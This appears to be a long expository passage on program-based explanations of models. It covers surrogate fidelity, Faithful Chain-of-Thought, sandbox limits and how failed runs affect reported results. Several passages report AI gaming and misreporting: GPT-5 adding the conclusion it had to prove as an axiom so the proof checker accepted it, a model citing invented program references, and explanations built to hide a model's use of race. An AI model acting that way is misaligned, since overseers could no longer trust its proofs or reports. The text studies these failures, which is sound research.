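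Paçacı and colleagues meant people to read these programs rather than run them, though they do suggest comparing the program with the network on random inputs. They translated this program into English, but their translation reverses the rule, so that the car goes when the red light is near and stops when it is far away. Running the program on any of the four examples shows the mistake, but a reader who saw only the English sentence could not check it this way.

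The experiment is small. It recovered one known rule with one threshold, and the synthesiser failed to find programs for networks with less than 90% accuracy. When asked for alternatives, the synthesiser also produced longer programs that matched the same four examples, so it is unclear why the shortest program should be believed over the others.

### The same outputs from a different process

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons, and this applies to all these surrogates. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and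 criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those two and not race.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that a surrogate can mislead even when it matches all of a model's predictions. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data. A model that tests whether $x_2\geq0$ and a surrogate that tests whether $x_1\geq0$ will then agree on every case, although the surrogate tests a feature the model doesn't use.

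They also showed how much this could matter in practice. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and wrote three sets of if-then rules to explain it, with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model's actual rules, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw rules that cited previous jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is very large.

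Models can also agree for different reasons even when no one has designed them to. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleting one sentence at a time to see which affected each model's answer. For the median pair, one model's scores accounted for 71.8% of the variation in the other's. For the changes in score caused by the deletions, the figure was only 45.1%. The gap narrowed among questions with the same correct answer, and reversed when both models were right. The surrogates in this study were language models rather than programs, but judging a program by its answers alone carries the same risk.

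The objection is weaker against the 2016 method than against a surrogate tested only on ordinary data, because random changes can separate features that normally go together. In the two-feature proof, setting $x_1$ to 1 and $x_2$ to −1 makes the model and the surrogate disagree. If the bank's model actually relied on postcodes, lowering the applicant's debts without changing her postcode would not reverse the refusal, and the debt program would fail the test. However, some of these inputs are unrealistic, such as a traffic light that is red and green at once, and a model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real cases.

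Liu and Yang's audit suggests that such queries can reveal a lot. They altered 24 of their stroke models, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and GPT-6 Astra found the alteration in 69 of 72 attempts. However, the prompt described the kinds of problem to look for, and 15% of the checkable problems GPT-6 Astra reported could not be found in the stroke models.

Part of the objection holds even with unlimited queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes methods that require a surrogate to match the model on every possible input. Such a surrogate would show what the bank's model does for any applicant, including how far she would have to reduce her debts to get the loan, but not whether the model multiplies her income by 0.4 or looks up the limit in a stored table, since both give the same outputs. To determine that,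 researchers need evidence from inside the model, such as the effect of replacing one of its parts with a program. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which accurately describes what fitting a program to outputs can establish.

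## Faithful Chain-of-Thought: a program that computes the model's answer

A surrogate program can match a model's answers without being used to produce them. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model write a program and taking the program's output as the answer. Their method is an alternative to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its reasoning in prose before answering.

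In one example from Lyu's thesis, the model's answer doesn't follow from its written calculation. John has 13 Lego sets and sells them at $15 each. He then buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. He spent $160 and kept $5, so he must have sold 11 sets and has 2 left. The model wrote that he sold all 13 for $195, added the $5 to get $200, and then answered 0. That answer could follow from the assumption that John sold every set, but not from the calculation that ends in $200.

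### Translation, then execution

The method has two stages. In the first, called translation, the language model sees a few worked examples and turns a new question into a program with comments. In the second, called problem solving, a deterministic solver runs the program, so the same program always gives the same result.

One of the thesis's questions is how many dozen eggs Claire eats in four weeks if she makes a three-egg omelet every morning. With its comments and variable names shortened, the model's program is:

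```python
# 1. Eggs in a dozen? (outside knowledge)
dozen = 12
# 2. Eggs in an omelet? (stated in the question)
per_omelet = 3
# 3. Omelets in a week? (outside knowledge: 7 days)
omelets = 7
# 4. Eggs in a week? (depends on 2 and 3)
weekly = per_omelet * omelets
# 5. Eggs in four weeks? (depends on 4)
total = weekly * 4
# 6. How many dozens? (depends on 1 and 5)
answer = total / dozen
```

Python calculates 21 eggs a week, then 84 in four weeks, and returns 7 dozen. When the same model reasoned in prose, it also reached 84 eggs but gave that as its answer without converting it to dozens. On a roof-shingling problem, the program returned the correct answer, 280, while the step-by-step prose ended at 120.

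The comments break the question into smaller ones, list the earlier results each one depends on, and give the sources of the facts. Lyu and colleagues want people who can't program to be able to follow and correct the reasoning.

The language and the solver vary with the task. For a story in which Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, whose son is Vincent, the model writes the two relationships, and a small rule-based engine looks up that a daughter's son is a grandson. For a kitchen robot, the model writes a goal, and planning software finds the actions that achieve it. For some general-knowledge questions, the model writes in Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules and deriving what follows from them.

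The difference from prose reasoning is easiest to see in symbols. Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ the chain of reasoning and $A$ the answer. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model generates both parts:

$$C\sim P(C\mid Q),\qquad A\sim P(A\mid Q,C).$$

With a program, it generates only the first:

$$C\sim P(C\mid Q),\qquad A=\mathrm{run}(C).$$

In the prose version, the model still has the question as input when it generates the answer, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the written reasoning. The interpreter runs the code without the question, so the question can affect the answer only through the code.

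### Two concurrent methods that aimed at accuracy

Two other groups had published similar methods in November 2022, about two months before Lyu and colleagues first posted theirs. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, also had a language model write Python and used the interpreter's result. Both groups wanted to get more answers right, while Lyu and colleagues were mainly interested in explanation.

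Chen and colleagues argue that language models make arithmetic mistakes, can't solve complicated equations and are inefficient at repeating a step many times. For example, a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has a chance of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of getting 50 in a row right. A Python loop can do the same additions in a few lines.

Gao and colleagues tested the arithmetic explanation directly. They replaced one number in each problem of GSM8K, a collection of school math questions, with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy with prose reasoning fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while accuracy with programs fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the model wrote almost the same prose for the small and large numbers, so it had usually kept the right plan and made mistakes in the arithmetic.

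Gao and colleagues left comments out of their math prompts because including them brought no benefit. When Chen and colleagues gave the model no worked examples, it sometimes reasoned in comments instead of code, so they made it less likely to generate `#`, which begins a Python comment. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, treated comments as part of the explanation.

### Accuracy in 2023

Lyu and colleagues compared programs with prose reasoning on ten datasets, using OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Programs did better on nine. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the datasets, with a single attempt and with a majority vote over 40 attempts.

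| Dataset | Task | Prose | Program | Prose, vote | Program, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school math | 63.3 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| AQuA | algebra | 42.1 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| SayCan | robot plans | 86.4 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 94.2 |
| Date Understanding | working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 | 63.8 | 85.5 |
| CLUTRR | family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 | 45.7 | 71.9 |
| StrategyQA | general knowledge | 72.5 | 63.0 | 79.8 | 65.2 |

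Not all of these gains come from running code. Least-to-most prompting, which has the model split a question into smaller ones and answer them in turn in prose, scored 76.6% on the date questions. That closes most of the gap between ordinary prose (59.9%) and Faithful Chain-of-Thought (81.6%). On GSM8K, however, it scored 38.3%, much worse than ordinary prose. Voting also reduced the GSM8K gain from 9 points to 2, probably because it cancels many of the occasional slips in a single prose answer.

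For GPT-4, the measured gain from programs depends even more on the choice of baseline. In Lyu's thesis, GPT-4 scores 95.0% on GSM8K with programs, 91.8% with least-to-most prompting, and 64.9% with chain-of-thought prose. Chen and colleagues report 92.0% for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prose on the same dataset. A gain of 3 to 5 points is therefore a better estimate of what programs added for that model than the 30-point difference between programs and chain-of-thought prose in the thesis.

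StrategyQA is the exception to the pattern. Its questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, depend on knowing facts and choosing which ones matter. Once the model has supplied the dates of Aristotle's life and the laptop's invention, the program only has to compare them. Chen and colleagues had guessed that programs would not be the best choice for this dataset, though they didn't test the guess. Writing code also created a new way to fail, because a syntax error can stop a program from running, while a grammatical mistake in prose still leaves an answer. Of the StrategyQA errors that Lyu and colleagues examined, 29% were related to syntax.

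The advantage also doesn't hold for every kind of formal problem. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found chain-of-thought prose more accurate than methods that translate a problem into logic for a solver. It warns that the prose can contain invented steps, so the more accurate method may not give the more faithful explanation.

### What happened without the solver

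To measure how much the solver contributed, Lyu and colleagues had the model write the program as before but then predict the answer itself. Accuracy dropped by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on the date questions and 19.4 on CLUTRR. The GSM8K result was only slightly better than the 19.6% that Codex scored when it answered without reasoning. Gao and colleagues saw a similar fall on GSM8K, from 72.0% to 23.2%.

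Removing the solver raised accuracy on SayCan by 2.9 points. The robot has only three kinds of action, and each action in the answer corresponds directly to a step in the plan the model has already written, so the solver has little left to compute. In the math problems, the answer is a single number that can be found only by carrying out all the steps.

The solver matters for explanation as well as accuracy. Without it, the model writes a program and then generates an answer without running it, so the answer is no more guaranteed to follow from the program than it would be from a free-text rationale.

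### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the step from the program to the answer. In her thesis, Lyu includes Program of Thoughts and PAL among methods that are "faithful by construction", but adds that "we should be extra cautious about this claim". She calls the translation stage opaque, and the university's project page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists making that stage interpretable as the remaining challenge.

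A weight-loss problem from the thesis shows that the model can make a mistake when it writes the program, which the guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover. Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. The question asks how much his weight would differ between the two diets after five weeks. He would be either 6.25 pounds lighter or 8.75 pounds heavier, a difference of 15 pounds. The model's program calculates both amounts correctly but then subtracts one from the other and gets 2.5. The program is a faithful explanation of that answer because the subtraction produced it, but it doesn't explain why the model treated a loss and a gain as changes in the same direction.

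*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about PAL. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes ProoFVer, which works on the wording of a claim instead of translating the whole sentence into a formal language. It changes the claim a few words at a time and labels the logical relation between the old and new wording. The sequence of labels alone determines the verdict. A reader can therefore see everything the verdict depends on, though a wrong label would still produce a wrong verdict.

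Majority voting narrows the guarantee further. The model writes 40 programs, the solver runs them, and the system returns the most common answer along with a program that produced it. Suppose 18 programs output 7, the number of dozens of eggs Claire eats, and 15 output 84 because they don't convert to dozens. The program the user sees computes 7, but the system's answer also depended on the other 39. If three of the 18 had also skipped the conversion, 84 would have won by 18 to 15, and the user couldn't have told from the displayed program how close the vote was.

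Some systems also put a language model after the solver. In the multiple-choice algebra problems that Chen and colleagues used, a program might find that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. The language model must then convert this into a time, 1:03 p.m., and pick the closest option. If it picks the wrong one, the system's answer is wrong even though the program is correct. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) studies this gap between a solver's verdict and the answer the user receives. In *Logic-LM*, either a language model or fixed rules can carry out this final step.

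### Comments that nothing enforces

The interpreter skips comments, so the guarantee covers only the code. If the last comment in Claire's program asked about ducks instead of dozens, the program would still return 7. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments do not force the comments and code to agree.

Martin's program contains a harmless example. In one comment, the question is how many weeks there are in five weeks, and the supporting fact is that a week has seven days. The code beneath it only stores the number 5. The fact is true, but no step of the calculation uses it, so a reader who relied on the comments would wrongly think it mattered.

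More serious mismatches appear in Lyu and colleagues' review of 100 wrong answers on GSM8K:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The comment asked a wrong subquestion | 49 |
| The comment was right but the code was wrong | 24 |
| The model misunderstood a subtle point in the question | 12 |
| The model stopped before finishing | 7 |
| The dataset's own answer was wrong | 5 |
| A subquestion was missing | 3 |

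For the largest group, Lyu and colleagues argue that someone who can't program could read the subquestions and correct the bad one. This advantage of the comments doesn't extend to the 24 cases in the second group, where a person who read only the English would find the right subquestion and have no reason to suspect the answer. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often comments and code disagree overall.

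Text that the interpreter ignores can still influence what the model writes. Variable names make no difference to Python, yet when Chen and colleagues replaced meaningful names with letters such as `a` and `b`, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Lyu and colleagues removed comments with little loss of accuracy on the math, date and robot tasks, but comments were crucial on CLUTRR, where a single-line instruction to answer a list of subquestions raised accuracy by 31.3 points. A comment may therefore influence the code below it without describing that code correctly.

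One reason to expect mismatches between the comments and the code is that these methods don't reward a model for making them agree. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute their small models' false explanations to the same missing incentive, but those models had also learned from mismatched examples, so their error rate doesn't show how often Codex or a newer model would write a false comment.

Lyu and colleagues also asked crowd-workers to judge whether the reasoning chains were correct. These ratings measure plausibility, or whether a chain looks like a sensible way to solve the problem. Some workers made mistakes, which limits how reliable the ratings are. The ratings are evidence about whether the model translated the problem sensibly. They aren't needed to establish that the code produced the answer, because the interpreter computes the answer by running the code.

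### Facts that the model supplies

In Claire's program, the 3 comes from the question, while the 12 and the 7 come from the model. Few people would dispute how many eggs make a dozen, but other programs rest on less familiar facts. One of Lyu and colleagues' examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. The model first answers two subquestions in prose, about the density of a pear and the density of water. It then writes the answers as Datalog facts, and the solver compares them. Here is the same reasoning in Python, with an illustrative density for the pear:

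```python
pear = 0.6    # grams per cubic centimetre
water = 1.0
sinks = pear > water
```

The program returns `False`, so the pear floats. If the model had written 1.2 for the pear, the program would return `True`, and the system would answer that pears sink. Python would raise no error, because the comparison would still be valid. Both programs explain their answers equally faithfully, even though the second rests on a false premise.

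A correct answer doesn't show that the premise is true either. If the model had written 0.3, the program would still output that the pear floats. The program also doesn't show where the number came from. The model may have recalled a measured density, guessed one, or generated a number to fit an answer it had already reached.

The program therefore explains less here than in the egg problem, where it carries out most of the steps needed to answer the question. With the pear, the hard part is supplying the density, and the model does that before the solver starts. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the model must count the vegetables in a list that also includes a chair, two tables and three fridges. It writes out the vegetables with their quantities, and Python adds them up to get 7. The interpreter guarantees that the sum is correct, but the model alone classifies the items as vegetables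 or not.

A program can also contain a wrong number when the correct one is in the model's input. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of cases, the program had the right formula but the wrong values, such as a figure from the wrong place in the table. In 33% the formula was wrong, and in 15% both were. The other 5% turned out to be correct. The code puts each value on its own line, so a reader with the table can check the values without redoing the arithmetic.

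In the most extreme case, the false premise is the answer itself. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solve 303 logic problems in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In one set-up, the model first translated the problem into axioms, the statements that a proof may take for granted, and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. Across three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Lean accepted these proofs because any statement follows from itself.

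GPT-5 tended to invent axioms after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating by either model when it wrote the translation and the proof in a single pass. Both models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof rather than force one, even when the prompt told them which answer to prove. The invented axioms therefore came partly from the set-up, which left GPT-5 with a fixed translation that was sometimes too weak to support the conclusion.

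Kim and colleagues could catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to find because it made them in the original translation. In one problem from the single-pass set-up, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. In its reasoning trace, it noted this reading and concluded that the answer was uncertain. Its final answer was "true", but the correct answer was "false". A second language model that checked the translation missed the change.

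## How time limits and failed runs change what gets explained

DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation still led to an answer. Other generated programs crash, time out or print nothing. The explanation the user then gets depends on the sandbox's limits and on how its designers chose to handle failed runs.

### From the model's text to a result

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, trained a model that writes Python to examine pictures. One question is about the colour of a pair of slippers on a boat, which fill a tiny part of a photograph 2,251 pixels wide and 1,500 high. The model's program, slightly shortened, is:

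```python
import cv2, os
image = cv2.imread("12.jpg")
x1, y1, x2, y2 = 1100, 850, 1300, 950
crop = image[y1:y2, x1:x2]
zoomed = cv2.resize(crop, None, fx=2, fy=2)
cv2.imwrite("processed_1.jpg", zoomed)
print("processed_1.jpg")
```

The program crops a rectangle around the slippers, doubles its size and saves it. The sandbox returns the enlarged picture, which the model examines before answering "blue". Here the program only supplies evidence, which the model uses to produce the answer.

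Before a program can run, software has to find it in the model's reply. CodeV prompts the model to put code between two markers, and the sandbox runs only complete blocks. If the model leaves out the closing marker, the code doesn't run, even if it is correct.

The next check is for forbidden operations. Hou and colleagues block programs that would delete, move or rename files. *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a similar system for pictures, scans the code for operations such as `remove` and `rename`. If such a scan looks only at names, it will also block `prices.remove(0)`, which just removes an item from a list. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026), which writes and tests solutions to programming problems, prevents programs from importing certain modules, including `os`. The slipper program would therefore fail in ExecuGraph's sandbox because of its first line,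 although it never uses `os` to do anything harmful.

CodeV and Thyme also patch the code before running it, correcting indentation, adding missing imports and trimming crop coordinates that go past the edge of the picture. Zhang and colleagues added these repairs because models with around 7 billion parameters often get such details wrong, and they describe the repairs as leaving the code's function unchanged. That is true of indentation but less so of coordinates. If the model had set the right edge of its rectangle to 2,400, the sandbox would have cropped at 2,251, and the model's own code would describe a different rectangle from the one cropped. An accurate explanation has to show the patched code. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an assistant for research groups that avoids this problem by giving the user exactly the script that ran, with its data file and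 figure, so that the user can run it again.

One program may also depend on earlier ones. CodeV and Thyme keep variables and imports from one program to the next, so the last program in a session may not run by itself. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps them too, but undoes everything that a failed program changed. If a program raises a count from 4 to 5 and then crashes, the count goes back to 4. But the model still receives the error message, so a failed program can influence the next one without leaving any trace in the interpreter. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote its final program may need to see the failed ones too.

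Finally, the sandbox collects what the program printed, any error message and any pictures it made. A run can end with a value, an exception (an error that stops the program), a timeout, or output that is empty or incomplete. Output is empty if, for example, the program calculates the right number but never prints it. In *GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs to help forecast a person's blood glucose, and the sandbox keeps at most 32,000 bytes of printed output. If a program prints more, the sandbox keeps the beginning and the end, with a note between them giving the number of bytes left out. Without the note, the model could mistake part of a list of glucose readings for the whole list.

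### Slow programs and endless ones

A program that needs 12 seconds succeeds or fails depending on where it runs:

| System | Use of programs | Time limit per run | 12-second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuGraph | solving programming problems | 5 s (default) | fails |
| GlucoAgent | forecasting blood glucose | 8 s | fails |
| Thyme | examining pictures | 10 s | fails |
| CodeDance | examining pictures | 15 s (default) | finishes |

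The limits also measure different things. Sun and colleagues allow 8 seconds of elapsed time, 8 seconds of processor time and 512 MiB of memory. A program that waits for a slow disk uses up its elapsed time but hardly any processor time. Fischer and colleagues also limit elapsed time, and can restrict programs to one or two processor cores when the group needs its cluster for running language models. A program that normally finishes in time could then fail with the same code and input.

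Designers can't avoid the problem by stopping only the programs that would never finish, because no general test can identify them. Suppose someone had written a function, `halts(program, data)`, that always correctly returned `True` if a program would finish on some data and `False` if it would run forever. Anyone could then write:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
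        while True: pass
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program. It loops forever if `halts` predicts that the program would finish when given its own text, and finishes if `halts` predicts that the program would loop. If `contrary` finishes when given its own text, `halts` must have wrongly returned `False`. If it loops forever, `halts` must have wrongly returned `True`. So nobody can write a `halts` function that is right about every program.

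Strictly, this proof assumes unlimited memory. With 512 MiB, and ignoring files, a program has a finite number of possible memory states. If it runs long enough without outside input or randomness, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. But 512 MiB is $2^{32}$ bits, which allows $2^{2^{32}}$ states, so waiting for a repeat is infeasible.

It is often easy to tell whether a particular program would run forever. The slipper program has no loop of its own, so if it timed out, the likely cause would be a slow disk or a busy machine. In general, though, a timeout shows only that a program had not finished by the limit on a particular machine, so recording it as "endless loop" would be a guess.

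### Five things to do about a failed run

Designers have tried several responses to failure, and each leaves a different explanation:

| Response | With a surrogate program | With an answer-producing program |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it and use another | The best match among the programs that ran | The program that did supply the answer |
| Score it zero | No explanation, but the average reflects the failure | No explanation and no answer |
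| Return the error for repair | A revised program, with its fidelity still to measure | The version that finally ran |
| Fall back on prose | A free-text rationale for a decision the model had already made | A free-text rationale, with no guarantee that the answer follows from it |
| Have a language model simulate the failing line | A program whose outputs partly come from another model | A program in which a model supplied some of the values |

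A system can discard failing instructions while it is still writing the program. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced the AQuA algebra problems that Lyu and colleagues later used. Its model writes a program whose instructions produce a worked solution in prose. For a question about the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of cards, one instruction converts the "52" in the question into a number, another calculates that there are 1,326 ways to draw two cards, and others write the surrounding words. As the program grows, the system runs each candidate instruction and removes any that causes an error, such as taking the logarithm of zero.

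After the prose ends, the system allows only instructions that output one of the option letters, A to E, so every question gets an answer. But an instruction can simply write "C" whether or not the calculation led to option C, so the program can still contain a gap in its reasoning. The method chose the right option for 36.4% of problems, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

When a search for a surrogate discards any program that crashes, a program that runs on every input can win even if it matches the model less often. A rule that matches the bank's model on 99 applicants but divides by zero on the hundredth would lose to a cruder rule that returns an output for all 100. Scoring by the share of all inputs matched would favour the first rule, which would lose credit for only one applicant.

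Zero is also the score that Hayes and colleagues give malformed programs. During training, Song and colleagues go further and subtract half a point for each failed run, even if the model's final answer is right. Part of the penalty carries back to earlier programs in the same session. With $r_m$ equal to −0.5 if program $m$ fails and 0 if it runs, its score is

$$R_m=r_m+0.2\,R_{m+1}.$$

If the first of two programs runs and the second fails, the second scores −0.5 and the first scores −0.1. When Song and colleagues removed this penalty, the share of programs that ran fell sharply. The penalty trains a model to write code that runs, but a trivial program that runs also avoids it.

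#### Returning the error

Repair gives the model the error message and another attempt. Deekshith and colleagues report how this changed the remaining failures on 30 textbook programming problems. Their logs record separate error tokens for syntax errors, runtime errors, timeouts, wrong answers, empty output and violations of the sandbox's rules. The table gives the main categories as percentages of failed attempts:

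| Error token | One attempt | Up to two retries |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Runtime error | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong answer | 23.4 | 60.0 |
| Sandbox violation | 12.8 | 40.0 |

After retries, every remaining failure was either a wrong answer or a violation of the rules. Retries raised the overall pass rate by 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 23.3 points, so the benefit is uncertain. In a more elaborate set-up, with separate language-model calls for planning, reviewing and optimising the code, sandbox violations made up 41.0% of failures. If a single token had stood for all failures, readers could not have seen this, and might have blamed the programs' reasoning for failures that were partly due to limits on what code was permitted.

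An error message can show the model why a program stopped without showing the correct output. Suppose the four-line lending program crashes because an applicant has no income. The model could repair it by adding `if income == 0: return "approve"`. The program now runs for her, but if it is a surrogate for the bank's model, the new line is wrong if that model refuses people with no income. If the program makes the decision itself, the line has become part of the bank's lending policy, perhaps without anyone at the bank choosing it. The final code then faithfully explains her approval, but a reader would need to see the earlier error to understand why the line was added.

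Munin allows at most three repair attempts and stops sooner if the same type of error recurs in the same place. Fischer and colleagues also keep the model from writing the tests that its repaired code must pass, because it could pass by making them easier.

#### Falling back on prose

CodeV also returns errors to the model, but the model may ignore them and continue without code. A test by Hou and colleagues suggests that this would rarely change the final answer. When they removed every picture that the programs returned, the model's written reasoning changed in 79.2% of cases, but its final answer changed in 8.4%. The model often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. A user who would get the same answer either way would need to know whether a program had contributed to it.

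As a partial remedy, GlucoAgent gives each program that finishes without an error a reference number computed from the case, the code and its output. When the model submits a forecast, it must cite the programs that support its written reason, and the system checks that the references exist. Across 576 forecasts, the system rejected 39 submissions, 38 of them for invented references, and the model corrected all 39.

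A valid reference proves that a program ran and what it returned, but not that the forecast follows from the output. The model enters the forecast values itself, and the checks don't compare them with the program's results. If all the programs fail, the model may submit a forecast without citing any, which leaves only the prose reason as an explanation. If the model never makes a valid submission, Sun and colleagues record a failure and don't substitute another forecast.

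#### Simulating the line that fails

Li, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, treat some failures as an intended part of the method. An early version of *Chain of Code* gives the example of counting the countries whose capitals are landlocked. A language model might write:

```python
count = 0
for capital in capitals:
    if is_city_landlocked(capital):
        count += 1
```

Python can do the counting, but the function `is_city_landlocked` is undefined, and writing it would require a database of coastlines. When the interpreter reaches the function, the system catches the error and has a language model simulate the result. The method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 12 points more than chain-of-thought prose.

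This is a compromise between two older approaches that *Chain of Code* describes. In ScratchPad, a language model simulates the program and tracks its variables, while in Program of Thoughts an interpreter runs all of the code. In the landlocked example, a language model supplies the yes-or-no answers, as it did the pear's density, and Python guarantees only the count. A record of which lines the model simulated would therefore be a useful part of the explanation.

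The approach could also hide real mistakes. If the model misspells `count` as `cuont`, Python raises the same undefined-name error as it does for `is_city_landlocked`. If a language model then guesses the intended value, the program would keep running with the mistake still in the displayed code.

Simulation also makes a surrogate's fidelity harder to interpret. The bank might find that a program matches its lending model on 95% of applicants, but if a language model supplied some of the values, that figure would measure the program and the language model together. The same program could have a different fidelity with another language model.

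### Coverage and fidelity

Suppose the bank runs a surrogate program on 100 past applications. It returns a decision for 80 of them, and 76 of those decisions match the bank's model. Another 12 runs crash and 8 time out. Coverage is 80%, but fidelity depends on what happens to the 20 failures:

$$\frac{76}{80}=95\%\quad\text{if the bank leaves them out},\qquad \frac{76}{100}=76\%\quad\text{if it counts them as mismatches}.$$

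If a program gives an output in 80% of runs, and 95% of those outputs match the model's prediction, then it gives a matching output in $0.95\times0.80=0.76$, or 76%, of all runs. The 95% figure is useful to someone who already has an output and wants to know how far to trust it, while the 76% figure is useful to someone who wants to know how often the program will give a matching output.

Whether failed runs are counted can reverse a comparison. A simpler program might return a decision for all 100 applicants and match the model on 85. Its 85% is lower than the more complex program's 95% if the bank leaves out failures, but higher than that program's 76% if the bank counts them as mismatches. Reporting coverage alongside either figure lets a reader work out the other.

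A longer time limit would change the results again. If all eight slow runs finished, between 76 and 84 of 88 decisions would match, so fidelity would be 86% to 95% among applicants with a decision. The bank can't tell where in this range fidelity would fall without running the program for longer, and some of the eight runs might never finish.

Failures also tend to affect particular groups. If all 12 crashes come from dividing by an income of zero, the 95% excludes everyone without an income. Someone who reads it as the program's general fidelity would be wrong about people such as students and unpaid carers, no matter how many applicants the bank had tested.

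Coverage is easy to raise artificially. The bank could add an instruction that returns "refuse" whenever the program hits an error or times out. If the model had refused 14 of the 20 affected applicants, fidelity would be 90% with full coverage. But the program would give no reason based on income, debts or missed payments for those 20 people. The bank should count these default decisions separately, since they reflect the error handling rather than the lending rule.

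When programs produce the answers, the same arithmetic applies to accuracy instead of fidelity. If programs answer 80 of 100 math problems and get 76 right, accuracy is 95% on the problems they answered and 76% on all of them. If the system then falls back on prose for the other 20 and gets 12 right, total accuracy rises to 88%, but only 80 of the 100 answers come with code that computed them.

### When failures vote or agree

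Majority voting can return an error as the answer if failed runs count as votes. Suppose a model writes 40 programs for the question about how many dozen eggs Claire eats. Thirteen return the correct answer, 7, and 12 return 84, the number of eggs before conversion to dozens. The other 15 fail, and the experimenter records each as `ERROR`. If the system picks the most common result, it returns `ERROR`.

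Leaving out the failures makes 7 the winner by 13 votes to 12. If eight programs crashed and seven timed out, recording a different token for each type of failure also makes 7 the winner. But if 14 of the 15 had crashed, `CRASH` would still win, with 14 votes. If the system requires more than half of all 40 votes, it returns no answer under any of these rules. A report of voting results needs to state the rule because the same programs can produce different results under different rules.

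*Majority Voting For Code Generation* applies voting to the programs themselves. It compares how they behave on test inputs and selects a representative one, which substantially improved results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Such a method also needs a rule for crashes. Programs that crash on every test input look identical if the system records each crash as `ERROR`, even if one has a missing bracket and another a misspelled variable. Programs that run but have different bugs may produce different outputs and split into small groups, so the crashing programs could form the largest group if crashes count as behaviour.

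Error tokens can also inflate agreement between two programs. Suppose two surrogate programs fail on the same 20 of 100 applicants and agree on 60 of the other 80. If shared failures count as agreement, the programs agree on 80% of applicants. If only decisions count, they agree on 60% of all applicants, or 75% of those for whom both returned a decision. Counting failures would also give 100% agreement to two programs that crash on every input and therefore explain no predictions.

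In Python, `None == None` is `True`, but `float("nan") == float("nan")` is `False`, where `nan` is a standard value for a missing number. An experimenter who stores failures as `None` may therefore accidentally count two failed runs as agreement, while one who stores them as `nan` may accidentally count them as disagreement. Separating the failures before comparing any outputs is safer.

### Failures that come from somewhere else

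Some failures are unrelated to the generated program. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) had two OpenAI models translate written theories into sets of equations to see whether the text's layout affected the result. An evaluation program then changed the inputs and recorded how the outputs responded. Three runs timed out in the second stage.

The three timeouts occurred while software on the researcher's computer was verifying files that documented the study's integrity. The software had not yet read any of the equations for those runs, so the equations could not have caused the delay. Panossian repeated only those three runs and obtained complete data for all 320 samples. One field in the records is still marked `INVALID` because the study plan allowed only one attempt. Counting every timeout as a faulty program would have wrongly blamed the equations,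 and a reader who checked only that field might have discarded usable data.

Deekshith and colleagues use a separate label, `harness_error`, for failures in the software that runs the tests. In their most elaborate set-up, 2.3% of failed attempts carry this label. Without it, these failures would count against the generated code.

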